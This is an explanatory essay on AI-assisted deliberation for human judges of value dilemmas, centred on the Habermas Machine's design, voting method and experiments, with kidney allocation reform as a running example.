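# AI-assisted deliberation for human judges of hard value dilemmas

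## What makes a value dilemma too hard for human judges, and what could AI add?

In AI-assisted deliberation, AI systems help people think a question through before they decide it. Here, the questions are value dilemmas, which are choices where important values conflict, so every option sacrifices something. For example, a hospital faces one when two patients need its only free bed. The people are judges, who decide, alone or on a panel, which resolution of a dilemma is better.

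Companies that build AI systems want human verdicts on value dilemmas so they can check how well their systems handle them. A reference judgment is a human verdict that the companies use as the standard for grading an AI's answer. An unassisted judgment is a verdict that a judge gives without help from AI. Unassisted judgments may be poor on the hardest dilemmas, which would make them a poor standard for grading AI answers.

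### Where written rules run out

Developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, but they don't expect the documents to settle everything in advance. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, mostly favors good judgment over strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It concedes that judgment is harder to evaluate. Anyone can check whether a rule was broken by reading its text, but checking a judgment requires another judgment to compare it with.

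Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where model specifications fail to give clear guidance. They drew random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values, had AI models write over 410,000 user requests that set one value of a pair against the other, and put the requests to twelve leading models of the time. In one request, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Some of that divergence only reflects differences in what companies train their models to do. But five of the models came from OpenAI and shared one published specification. Where those five disagreed most, all five failed a check against it in 9.7% of cases,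 compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Any two of the three AI graders that ran the check, reading the same specification, agreed only about 70% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often users raise a real conflict. Anthropic thinks this happens in a small minority of conversations, but when it does, the grader has to make the decision.

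Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this latitude to a court's discretion. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One possible reply assures the user that they are healthy and need sleep. Another mentions brain tumours and tells them to see a doctor at once. A gentler one also recommends a doctor and assures them that the doctor will help. Accuracy, referral to experts and easing anxiety are all good, and which reply a judge prefers depends on how the judge ranks these principles.

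A choice like that usually enters an AI system through a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how people would rate an output. Judges see two answers, y₁ and y₀, to a request x and pick one. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and developers commonly assume that scores and choices are related in this way:

P(judges prefer y₁ to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the judges' choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, while keeping it close to an earlier version. Buyl and colleagues complain that a bare choice hides the reasons behind it.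 The formula supports this complaint, because two answers get equal scores if half the judges pick each, whether the judges were indifferent or bitterly divided.

The other use of reference judgments is to score a test. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. The benchmark has 500 public dilemmas, each with 10 to 30 human-written criteria for a good analysis. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), an automated grader reads a model's response and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Because people wrote the criteria, a response gets no credit for a point they overlooked.

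### How far a judge can reach

A judge's reach is the range of difficulty over which the judge's verdicts are reliable. Most people can tell that a chatbot should not mock a grieving user, but it is much less clear that they can say how it should advise someone torn between a dying parent and a child in trouble. Developers have the least other guidance on dilemmas like the second.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives four reasons why people's direct answers to questions about values may be poor.

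Bias can make a value dilemma too hard for human judges. This includes ethical biases, such as favouring one's own group, as well as ordinary errors of thinking. People mostly answer a direct question quickly and intuitively, but the judgments developers want also involve slow deliberation. Judges may also lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require knowing both medicine and law, and some questions call for more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Judges also have limited thinking capacity. Even with every relevant fact about a city, a judge could not work out the best transit system for it in an afternoon.

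Their remaining reason is that the right answer may depend on the community. They illustrate this with the trust game, an experiment in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. The right thing may be to return at least half in one community and something else in another. A researcher can find the local norm by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, but not by asking how much most players do return. A lone judge cannot work out the norm by thinking harder, because the missing information is about other people.

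### The answer a better-placed judge would give

Irving and Askell nevertheless think that a right answer exists in these cases. It is whatever the judge would say if they had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as it takes, and had someone to point out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases.

Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers usually use for a more modest state, in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together after each has been revised in light of the other. Suppose someone believes that scarce medicine should go wherever it adds the most years of life, but recoils on noticing that this would put nearly every sixty-year-old behind nearly every thirty-year-old. They can amend the principle or decide that their reaction was a prejudice, and they continue revising until their principles and judgments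 no longer conflict. A real judge can do some of this. But a person could resolve every such conflict while ignorant of half the facts, and Irving and Askell's definition rules this out by adding unlimited knowledge and time, which no one has.

Irving and Askell have doubts about the definition. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. Moral judgment comes from a messy combination of brain processes in which reasoning plays a limited role. If so, removing errors may not reveal a settled set of values. They consider it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is even well defined for humans. It might not be if the same judge would reach different conclusions depending on which arguments came first, and anyone helping the judge would then be partly choosing the conclusion. They reply that a method doesn't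 need this ideal, because it makes sense to try to convince people by argument even if they rely on intuition and emotion, but they admit it isn't obvious that this works.

They also think individuals and cultures will go on disagreeing about which actions are good, even at reflective equilibrium. They want an AI system to recognise when a question turns on such a disagreement, and then to choose an action that is reasonable on every view, return the question to people, or hold off. They acknowledge that inaction is sometimes impossible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other, but they believe it is usually available as a safe fallback for long-term safety.

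That seems too hopeful for many value dilemmas. Sometimes holding off just means that the existing arrangement goes on deciding who loses.

### Who should get the kidney?

The reform of kidney allocation in the United States shows the difficulty. In July 2012, 92,696 people were on the waiting list, far more than the number of kidneys available from deceased donors. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) opens with this reform as an example of public deliberation that worked but took 20 years. In the official record it took about 11 years, which is still a long time for people on dialysis. The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the allocation rules, ordered a review in 2003, and, according to the research institute Data & Society, the new system replaced the old one on December 4, 2014.

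The old kidney allocation system ranked patients mainly by how long they had waited. In OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, the kidney committee acknowledges that this may look fair, but objects that it did nothing to minimise deaths on the list or maximise survival after a transplant, and that patients differ in their ability to survive the wait. Kidneys likely to last for decades were going to people with few years left, while people who could expect to live much longer got kidneys likely to fail sooner.

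The committee ran more than 50 simulations of alternatives. It considered ranking everyone by the years of life they stood to gain from a given kidney, but transplant centres objected that a patient's place in the queue would then keep changing from one offer to the next. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an account of the researcher David Robinson's work on the reform, also reports a moral objection from a patient with polycystic kidney disease. This patient had kept failing kidneys working through healthy habits, and argued that a rule favouring the young would punish that effort by moving an older patient down the list.

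The committee next considered giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. KFF Health News reported that many experts thought this fairer than ignoring age, but the Justice Department warned that it could be illegal discrimination, and the committee dropped the idea. It finally proposed giving the 20% of adults with the longest estimated survival priority for the best 20% of kidneys, and changing much less for everyone else. OPTN projected a gain of 8,380 years of life annually. Age still affected priority, because it is one of the four inputs to the survival estimate.

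A version of that rule took effect in 2014, but the debate continued. *Impact of Comorbidities on the Long-Term Survival Rate of Patients*, a 2026 study of older recipients, still describes a dilemma between maximising outcomes and fairness. In *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation*, Engen and Barletta (2026) ask whether priority for children should end at a fixed age or taper off.

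### Facts, reasoning and the weighing of values

A judge in the kidney case could be wrong about how many patients a given rule would save, or could have the numbers right but draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Two judges who agree on the numbers and reason correctly could still differ over how much a year of life should count against a year of waiting. AI might improve the facts, the reasoning or the weighing, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

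In work on a successor to the 2014 system, members of the transplant community say how much each consideration should matter, and analysts separately model what a proposed policy would do to patients, according to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees organ transplantation. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports on an exercise in which 431 participants compared pairs of patient profiles on a scale from 1, for equal importance, to 9. Medical urgency received the most weight, but the weights varied between groups, and participants split over whether a child or a past kidney donor should come first. Transplant hospital staff made up 65% of participants and patients 10%, so the unadjusted totals lean towards the staff's views. One participant wrote "this one is so hard" about choosing between a patient who would die without a transplant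 and a patient who might never find another match.

The comments also include an example of how reasoning can improve without any change in values. Participants had to choose between a child and an adult whose expected survival suited a long-lasting kidney. Some chose the adult because they thought a transplant should last. Others pointed out that a child would normally be expected to live a long time too, so longevity was partly a reason to choose the child as well. Someone who voted for the adult and then read this might switch sides while keeping the same values.

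Only a judge's factual beliefs can be fully checked against outside evidence. Researchers can count deaths and surviving transplants after a rule changes and compare the count with what the judge expected. Reasoning can be partly checked, because anyone can spot a contradiction, but a judge can be entirely consistent and still badly mistaken. The weighing of values has no comparable check, though philosophers who believe in objective moral truths will say that a correct weighing exists. Irving and Askell take no side on that and observe that objective goodness, if it exists, is not yet available as a target for training AI. It isn't available for grading a judge's verdicts either.

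Better facts can even make the gap more conspicuous. The team behind *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. They presented results from 50,000 simulations and highlighted four policies, each of which balances the objectives differently. Someone still has to pick one. (For now nobody is picking: according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency had OPTN pause work on the new system while it dealt with organs that were bypassing the official order.)

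The three-way split is rougher than it looks because, as Irving and Askell note, people's values are tangled up with their beliefs about the world. "Medical urgency," for example, is both a measurement and a claim to be served first. The split still helps clarify what an experiment can establish. Irving and Askell advise researchers to begin with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, because otherwise they can't tell whether the help worked. That is sensible, but doing better on such questions shows only that a judge has a better command of the facts or reasons better, not that the judge weighs values better.

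Researchers have developed three main kinds of AI help for judges. An AI mediator reads a group's positions and drafts a group statement, a text expressing common ground that the members could accept. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. An AI can also lay out the arguments and leave the verdict to the judge, for instance by drawing an argument map, a diagram of claims and how they support or attack each other. All three kinds raise a worry about circularity, which is when a reference judgment depends on the AI it is used to grade, or on a related AI.

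## How does the Habermas Machine find common ground, and what did its experiments show?

The Habermas Machine is the best-known AI mediator. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on small groups in the UK, usually of five people, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service.

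Each member of a group writes to the machine in private, without ever talking to the others, and the machine proposes a statement they might all accept. Human mediators do much the same in a caucus, where they meet each party to a dispute separately. Writing in private frees people from the pressure of an audience, but it also keeps them from getting to know the people they disagree with.

### From five opinions to one statement

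A round deals with one question and takes about 15 minutes. Each member first has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Opinions averaged 65 words, and most people gave a position and a reason for it.

A language model then reads the question and all the opinions and drafts a batch of candidate group statements. It drafted 16 at a time in the experiments, and Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example in their 2026 assessment of the system. A bigger batch makes it more likely that at least one candidate is acceptable to everyone, although the design does nothing to make the candidates differ beyond banning exact duplicates.

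A second, much smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. It is a personalised reward model, which also reads the opinion that a particular member wrote, so the same statement can score high for one member and low for another. If q is the question, oᵢ is member i's opinion, and s and t are two candidate statements, training fits the scores r to people's real rankings like this:

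P(member i ranks s above t) = σ(r(q, oᵢ, s) − r(q, oᵢ, t))

As before, σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The system ranks the candidates by score for each of the five members. It then treats these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and outputs the winner.

The system repeats this procedure to produce a short slate, normally of four statements, and the members then cast their first actual votes by ranking them. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The system drafts a new slate in the same way, this time using the critiques and the first winner as well as the original opinions. The members rank the new slate, and each then chooses between the first winner and the second.

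Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The one that drafts statements has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the one that predicts rankings has 1.4 billion. The team trained the drafting model on statements that people had rated highly and the predicting model on people's rankings of statements. The data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups.

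### Counting the votes

The system counts both the predicted and the real votes by the Schulze method. Suppose five people are discussing who should get donated kidneys, and there are three candidate statements:

- A: expected survival should decide.
- B: time on the waiting list should decide.
- C: expected survival should decide who gets the best fifth of the kidneys, and waiting time should decide the rest.

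They rank the statements like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

Only one member ranks C first, so C would come last if only first choices counted. The Schulze method instead compares the statements in pairs. Three of the five members prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B. C wins both comparisons, so it wins the election.

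A common form of ranked-choice voting would give a different result. It drops the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. Here, C would drop out first, the fifth member's vote would go to A, and A would beat B 3 to 2. The group would end up with A, even though two of its five members ranked A last and a majority preferred C to A.

Sometimes no statement wins all its contests. Suppose four of nine members rank the statements A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B 6 to 3, B beats C 7 to 2, and C beats A 5 to 4, so the majorities form a circle. The Schulze method breaks the circle by counting indirect wins as well as direct ones. A chain of wins is as strong as its weakest win, measured by the number of members on the winning side. A beats B with 6 members and B beats C with 7, so A's chain to C has a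 strength of 6. C's direct win over A has a strength of only 5, so A ranks ahead of C. A also ranks ahead of B, because A's direct win over B has a strength of 6 and B's chain to A through C has a strength of only 5, so A wins overall.

The method also stops near-copies from splitting the vote. A language model that drafts 16 statements may well write the same compromise several times in slightly different words. If only first choices counted, people who liked that compromise would split their votes among the copies, and a less popular statement could win.

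### Why the machine ranks statements instead of adding up scores

A ranking records which statement a member prefers and leaves out how strongly. The system's predecessor did use strength. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had a reward model score each candidate for each member, but they combined the scores directly. They considered a range of rules for doing this. At one end is the utilitarian rule, which picks the statement with the highest average score:

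W(s) = (r₁(s) + r₂(s) + … + rₙ(s)) / n

At the other end is a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls, who thought a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare. It ignores everyone except the member who likes the statement least:

W(s) = min(r₁(s), r₂(s), …, rₙ(s))

Suppose statement X scores 7 with four members and 1 with the fifth, while statement Y scores 5 with all of them. The utilitarian rule picks X because its average is higher (5.8 versus 5), while the Rawlsian rule picks Y because its lowest score is higher (5 versus 1).

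Bakker and colleagues compared the two rules and found no reliable difference, even though the choice between them looks like a moral decision about whose objections count. One possible reason is that a model trained to please a whole group seldom drafts anything like X. To test whether the statements depended on what people had written, they also secretly left some members' opinions out of the input. Those members were more likely to dissent from the result.

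In 2026 Tessler and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring votes to scores. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, which is questionable, and it may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. But votes don't measure how strongly people feel. In the example above, X beats Y by 4 to 1 under the Schulze method, and the fifth member's strong objection counts no more than a mild one would. Any protection the Habermas Machine gives minorities therefore has to come from the drafting and the critiques.

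Voting doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate either. The simulated ballots depend on what members write, so a member could overstate an opinion to move the statement closer to their own view. Tessler and colleagues say that the system assumes people are sincere, and that nobody yet knows what a clever manipulator could achieve.

### Does it write better statements than a human mediator?

The experiments involved 5,734 people, including those who supplied the training data, and each comparison used only a fraction of them. For the test against human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of about six. They picked one member of each group at random to be the mediator, gave that person some training, and promised a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members then saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine. They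 preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

The machine's win over amateur mediators was modest. The experiment also left out the critique round, so it compared only first drafts. A professional mediator who had heard the group's objections might have beaten the machine, or the machine might have gained more from the objections than the human did.

Members agreed more with the machine's statements than with the humans', even after the team allowed for length. Length could have given the machine an unfair advantage, because its statements averaged 126 words and the humans' averaged 105, and longer statements tended to get better ratings.

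The team also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They thought the human mediators' statements were more likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, which makes sense, since mediators may have views on the issues. But they saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The paper's abstract describes the machine's statements as more "unbiased", which is slightly stronger than these ratings support.

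The machine produced a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. Tessler and colleagues put less weight on beating human mediators than on the prospect of running many deliberations quickly and cheaply.

### What the critiques and the simulated election add

In the full procedure, members usually preferred the statement they had helped to revise over the initial winning statement. They chose the revised statement 68%, 64% and 66% of the time in three cohorts totaling 1,692 people.

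This could have been an illusion, since people tend to value what they have worked for and everyone had just spent time writing a critique. So the team ran another experiment in which 245 people all wrote critiques and then ranked a mixture of new statements, some of which the machine had drafted using the critiques and some without them. Members ranked the statements based on critiques higher, again after an adjustment for length. The critiques must therefore have contained information that the original opinions did not. This is plausible, because it is often easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to say in advance what it should contain.

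In the same three cohorts, the team compared the full system with versions that lacked the fine-tuned drafting model, the simulated election or both. According to the 2026 assessment, the election did the most to get people to endorse the statements. The machine seems to succeed more by producing many drafts and predicting well which one the group will accept than by writing unusually well.

An online explainer titled *Habermas Machine*, which draws on the paper's supplementary materials, describes a session in which a group compared all four versions on whether voting should be compulsory. The full system's statement won the first vote. It said compulsory voting might have benefits but was mostly against it, and it proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. After the critiques, the group chose a statement from a version without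 the simulated election. This statement differed from the first winner only in minor details. By the end, four of the five participants opposed fining people who don't vote. The fifth, who had dropped out during the critique phase, still dissented.

The winning text in this session contained a proposal that came from the AI. Good mediators also suggest ideas that neither side has thought of, but the group's endorsement of this proposal does not show that its members already believed it.

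### Did the groups end up less divided?

The system was trained to write statements that people endorse, not to change their minds, but Tessler and colleagues tested whether it did that too. Before and after the session, they asked members how strongly they agreed with a one-line position such as "Taxes are too high". They measured each group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60, and an evenly split group scores 0.

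Agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts. If a group of five is split 3 to 2 and one person switches to the majority, the group's score rises from 20 to 60, or 40 points. An average rise of eight points is therefore about what would happen if one person switched sides in one in five such discussions. In the first cohort, the share of groups in which everybody was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two cohorts showed similar shifts.

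To test whether learning what the others thought was enough to increase agreement, the team had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement. Agreement in those groups didn't change.

This shows that reading a few raw opinions isn't enough, but not that the mediator has to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. According to the explainer, human mediators and the machine were about equally good at raising agreement overall. The helpful part seems to be that a mediator, human or AI, reads all the opinions and writes down what they have in common.

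Members' own accounts are harder to interpret. In 60.3% of rounds they said their view hadn't changed, and in 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Someone with five minutes to write a paragraph may express their view poorly and then recognise it in a better-written text. Some people may also have changed their views without noticing. These measurements don't show whether a group that agrees more has also judged better.

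### What happened to the minority?

A mediator can make a group look united by writing down the majority's view. Groups disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the three cohorts, so the team could check whether the machine did this.

They used a language tool that turns a piece of text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for a plain "yes" and the numbers for a plain "no", and measured where each opinion and each group statement fell along it. Nearly all the group statements (96%) fell somewhere between the most extreme opinions in their group. The team then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority, using a model of this form:

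statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position

A statement is proportional if the minority's weight in it, w, equals the minority's share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the critiques. On a scale where the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the statement moved from 0.42 to 0.28, which is closer to the middle but still on the majority's side. Plausibly, this is because the first draft leans towards the majority, the minority objects in its critiques, and the second draft takes those objections into account.

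The measuring tool is rough. The position it assigned to a person's written opinion explained about 41% of the variation in how strongly that person said they agreed or disagreed. The tool also measures only where a text lies between yes and no, so a statement could have exactly the right position and still leave out the reason that mattered most to the minority. For example, a statement halfway between the old rule and the new one could omit the kidney patient's objection about healthy habits.

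Opinions still drifted towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more statements favouring the majority moved no further than other groups, which suggests that exposure to these statements did not cause the drift.

### The citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such assemblies, chose the participants to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social and economic background. They met for an hour a week for three weeks, in small groups that all discussed the same nine questions.

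Group agreement rose again. And because every group had the same questions, the team could look for shifts across the whole assembly. They found some evidence of a shift on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
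| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

All five shifts were towards agreeing with the position, so the machine may have been nudging people towards yes. The team checked whether groups that saw more statements on the yes side also moved further towards yes, and found no significant link. That is reassuring about one kind of bias, but it doesn't explain why separate groups moved in the same direction. The team's preferred explanation is that deliberation helped people discover a view they could share, roughly as Habermas would have predicted.

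Unlike most real citizens' assemblies, this one didn't hear from experts before deliberating. The machine can't make up for that, because it doesn't check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that older patients gain almost nothing from a new kidney, the machine could turn that belief into a clear and popular group statement. The 2026 assessment describes the lack of fact-checking as a deliberate choice to combine opinions fairly without judging their substance. So anyone who wants reference judgments can't rely on the machine alone to make up for what judges don't know.

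The questions were also easier, in some ways, than the dilemmas developers worry about. A language model generated 10,000 of them from 175 examples, and the team vetted them down to about 5,500, partly to avoid provoking offensive comments. They concern UK public policy, where a group can often compromise, for example by raising the minimum wage a little. A doctor with one bed and two patients can't compromise in this way, and a group statement expressing sympathy for both patients wouldn't settle who gets the bed. Nobody in these experiments had to choose who would lose, but the results still have some relevance to value dilemmas because questions about asylum and prisons involve deep conflicts of value.

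### What the developers now think is missing

In 2026 Tessler and colleagues still regard the system as promising, but most of their assessment concerns what could go wrong outside the laboratory.

The reward model may predict some members' votes more accurately than others'. It bases each prediction on a paragraph of the member's writing, and language models may be worse at this for people who write in non-standard English. Those members would then have less influence on which drafts reach the group, and because the simulated ballots aren't shown, no one would notice. The researchers suggest letting members see and correct their predicted rankings.

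Group size is another limitation. A language model can now read a thousand opinions at once, but a statement that a thousand people would accept might be short and bland. It would also be hard to check, since people could not easily tell whether the model had made up some of the opinions it combined. The proposed remedy is to work in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would produce a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at every layer. Nobody has shown that this works, and participants would still have to read, write and come back. To spare people this effort, *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on their behalf.

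The assessment also clarifies that people can endorse a group statement without believing it deep down. The researchers use "common ground" to mean what people are willing to accept for the purposes of a conversation, which can take the form "we agree on this and disagree on that". They want people to treat the machine's statements as proposals for further discussion, and they say the system isn't meant to produce binding policies. A developer who used a group statement as a reference judgment would be going beyond that intended use.

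Finally, the participants had nothing at stake. They were paid for their time, and no law changed as a result of what they said. Tessler and colleagues don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome mattered to them.

### Would a current model do better?

Chinchilla is very old by the standards of the field, but its small reward model predicted how people would rank statements better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model. The explainer reports that Gemini, which was given no special training for the task, still did better than chance. In this test, training on people's actual rankings helped more than model size. This is the original team's only direct evidence on whether a newer model would do better. It is now out of date, and it covers only the prediction of rankings, so it doesn't show how well a current model would mediate.

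Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, rebuilt the machine using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and compared it with their own method. Their method brings back the Rawlsian idea by building a statement a word or so at a time and searching for the wording that best suits the least satisfied member. To measure satisfaction, they prompted Llama with each member's opinion and calculated how unlikely the finished statement was, given that prompt. The scores are for the worst-placed member, and lower is better. Their best search method scored 2.87, the rebuilt Habermas Machine 9.67, and the original machine's statements 15.69.

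No humans took part in the experiment that produced those numbers. Llama played the members, wrote the critiques and graded the results. The winning method searched for statements that would do well on the same measure used to grade them, and Blair and Larson acknowledge that the original machine may have scored badly just because a different model wrote its statements. They also tested how well this kind of score predicts real people's ratings, using 42 people's opinions on abortion, and describe the correlation as still somewhat low. They covered only three questions from the Habermas Machine data. The method is an interesting idea for a better mediator, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would prefer the results.

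*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with real people, which tested an AI facilitator in a live group chat instead of the Habermas Machine's method. In groups of three, 879 people divided a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. They chatted for five minutes, and the facilitator joined in some rounds. One study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The other compared two ways of instructing Gemini with having no facilitator. The experiment wasn't a replication of the Habermas Machine, because it had no private opinions, batches of candidate statements or simulated elections. But its task is closer to a value dilemma than most of the UK policy questions, because money given to disaster relief can't also go to wildlife.

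The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement. They had little room to, since the typical group reached almost perfect agreement without help. People nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But in the transcripts, members' shares of the conversation were as unequal as before, and people spoke slightly less.

The facilitators did change where the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one version of the facilitator and 3.8 points less with the other. Nobody had instructed the AI to disfavour that charity. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the shift happened because the facilitator kept repeating the splits people had proposed, which could make one member's unusual proposal look like a serious option.

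They could detect this only by comparing against groups that had no facilitator. In the citizens' assembly, every member deliberated with the Habermas Machine, so there is no way to tell how far opinion on prisons or asylum would have moved without it.

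## Does agreement on a statement mean the judgment is better?

Suppose five people discuss who should get donated kidneys, and all five approve statement C from the earlier example, which allocates the best fifth of the kidneys by expected survival and the rest by waiting time. Their approval could show that they accept C to move the discussion on, that they believe it, that they reached it by a fair procedure, or that it is the right rule. A developer who grades AI answers against C needs it to be right, or at least close. The Habermas Machine experiments mostly measured whether people accepted a statement.

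### From accepting a statement to being right

One of the five might have waited six years for a kidney and still think waiting time should decide everything. She might approve C because she prefers it to a rule based purely on survival, and because the others seem to want it. Tessler and colleagues would still count this as common ground, because their definition doesn't require belief. But if someone asked her privately a week later, she would put waiting time first. A developer who recorded her vote for C as belief in C would therefore get her judgment wrong.

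Even if all five sincerely believe C, they might believe it because the mediator's draft left out the objection about patients who had looked after their failing kidneys, and nobody noticed. People's own sense of fairness is only a partial check on this. In surveys after the Habermas Machine sessions, members mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which is encouraging. But members had no way of finding out if the machine had predicted their hidden ballots badly.

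A fair procedure can also produce a bad verdict. Tossing a coin to choose between two allocation rules is fair but gives no information about which is better. Discussion improves on the coin because it brings out reasons, but only those that someone present can think of. Five healthy people in their thirties could treat each other fairly and still agree on a rule whose burdens fall entirely on people in their seventies. Tessler and colleagues note that a decision often affects far more people than discussed it, and they see this as a reason to include many more people in deliberation.

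### Does being vague win approval?

Here is a statement that all five members might find easier to approve than C:

- D: kidneys should go to patients in a way that respects the time they have waited and makes the best use of every organ.

Then an excellent kidney becomes available. One candidate is 64 and has waited six years, and the other is 30 and has waited one. Under C, the younger patient gets the kidney, assuming that patient can expect to live longer. D doesn't settle who gets it, and the five members would probably start arguing again.

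*Agora* (2026) presents a tool for teaching people to find consensus by practising with AI personas. The paper includes a scoring rubric that separates a statement's quality from its popularity. The rubric's example is "the wage should be fair", which may get wide support and still deserve a low score.

Mediators trained to win approval might therefore learn to be vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements really do win more support. Their measure ignores how vague a text sounds and looks at whether people agree on what it implies. They take a set of concrete cases and ask a varied group of raters whether the statement permits a particular decision in each. If p is the average answer for a case, where 1 means that every rater thinks the statement permits the decision and 0 means that none does,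 then:

ambiguity = average over all cases of 4 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose ten raters consider whether each statement permits giving the excellent kidney to the 30-year-old. If nine think statement C does, C scores 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 on this case. If they split evenly over statement D, D gets the maximum score of 1.

Dong and colleagues applied the measure to four public consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. All four were held on Pol.is, an online platform where people post short statements and vote on each other's. Pol.is groups people who tend to vote alike, and the team scored each statement by the lower of its approval rates in the two main groups. More ambiguous statements did not reliably score higher.

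They also looked at the Habermas Machine's own statements on eight topics, using only groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the position under discussion. When a statement was more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed with it, and more people slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

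This is encouraging for AI mediation, but the evidence is indirect. A language model simulated the raters, and the only comparison with human raters covered 20 university policies on free speech, where the two sets of scores correlated at 0.48. The result also concerns averages. A group that slightly agrees with D has still approved it, so a developer has to check each statement against concrete cases before using it.

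### Is agreement the wrong goal?

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI could benefit deliberation but worries about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether that agreement is morally inclusive. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe draws on Habermas's theory, in which participants must be seeking agreement for the right sort of discussion to happen, because people who only want to impose their position aren't really deliberating. The theory does not hold that deliberation should be designed to reach consensus.

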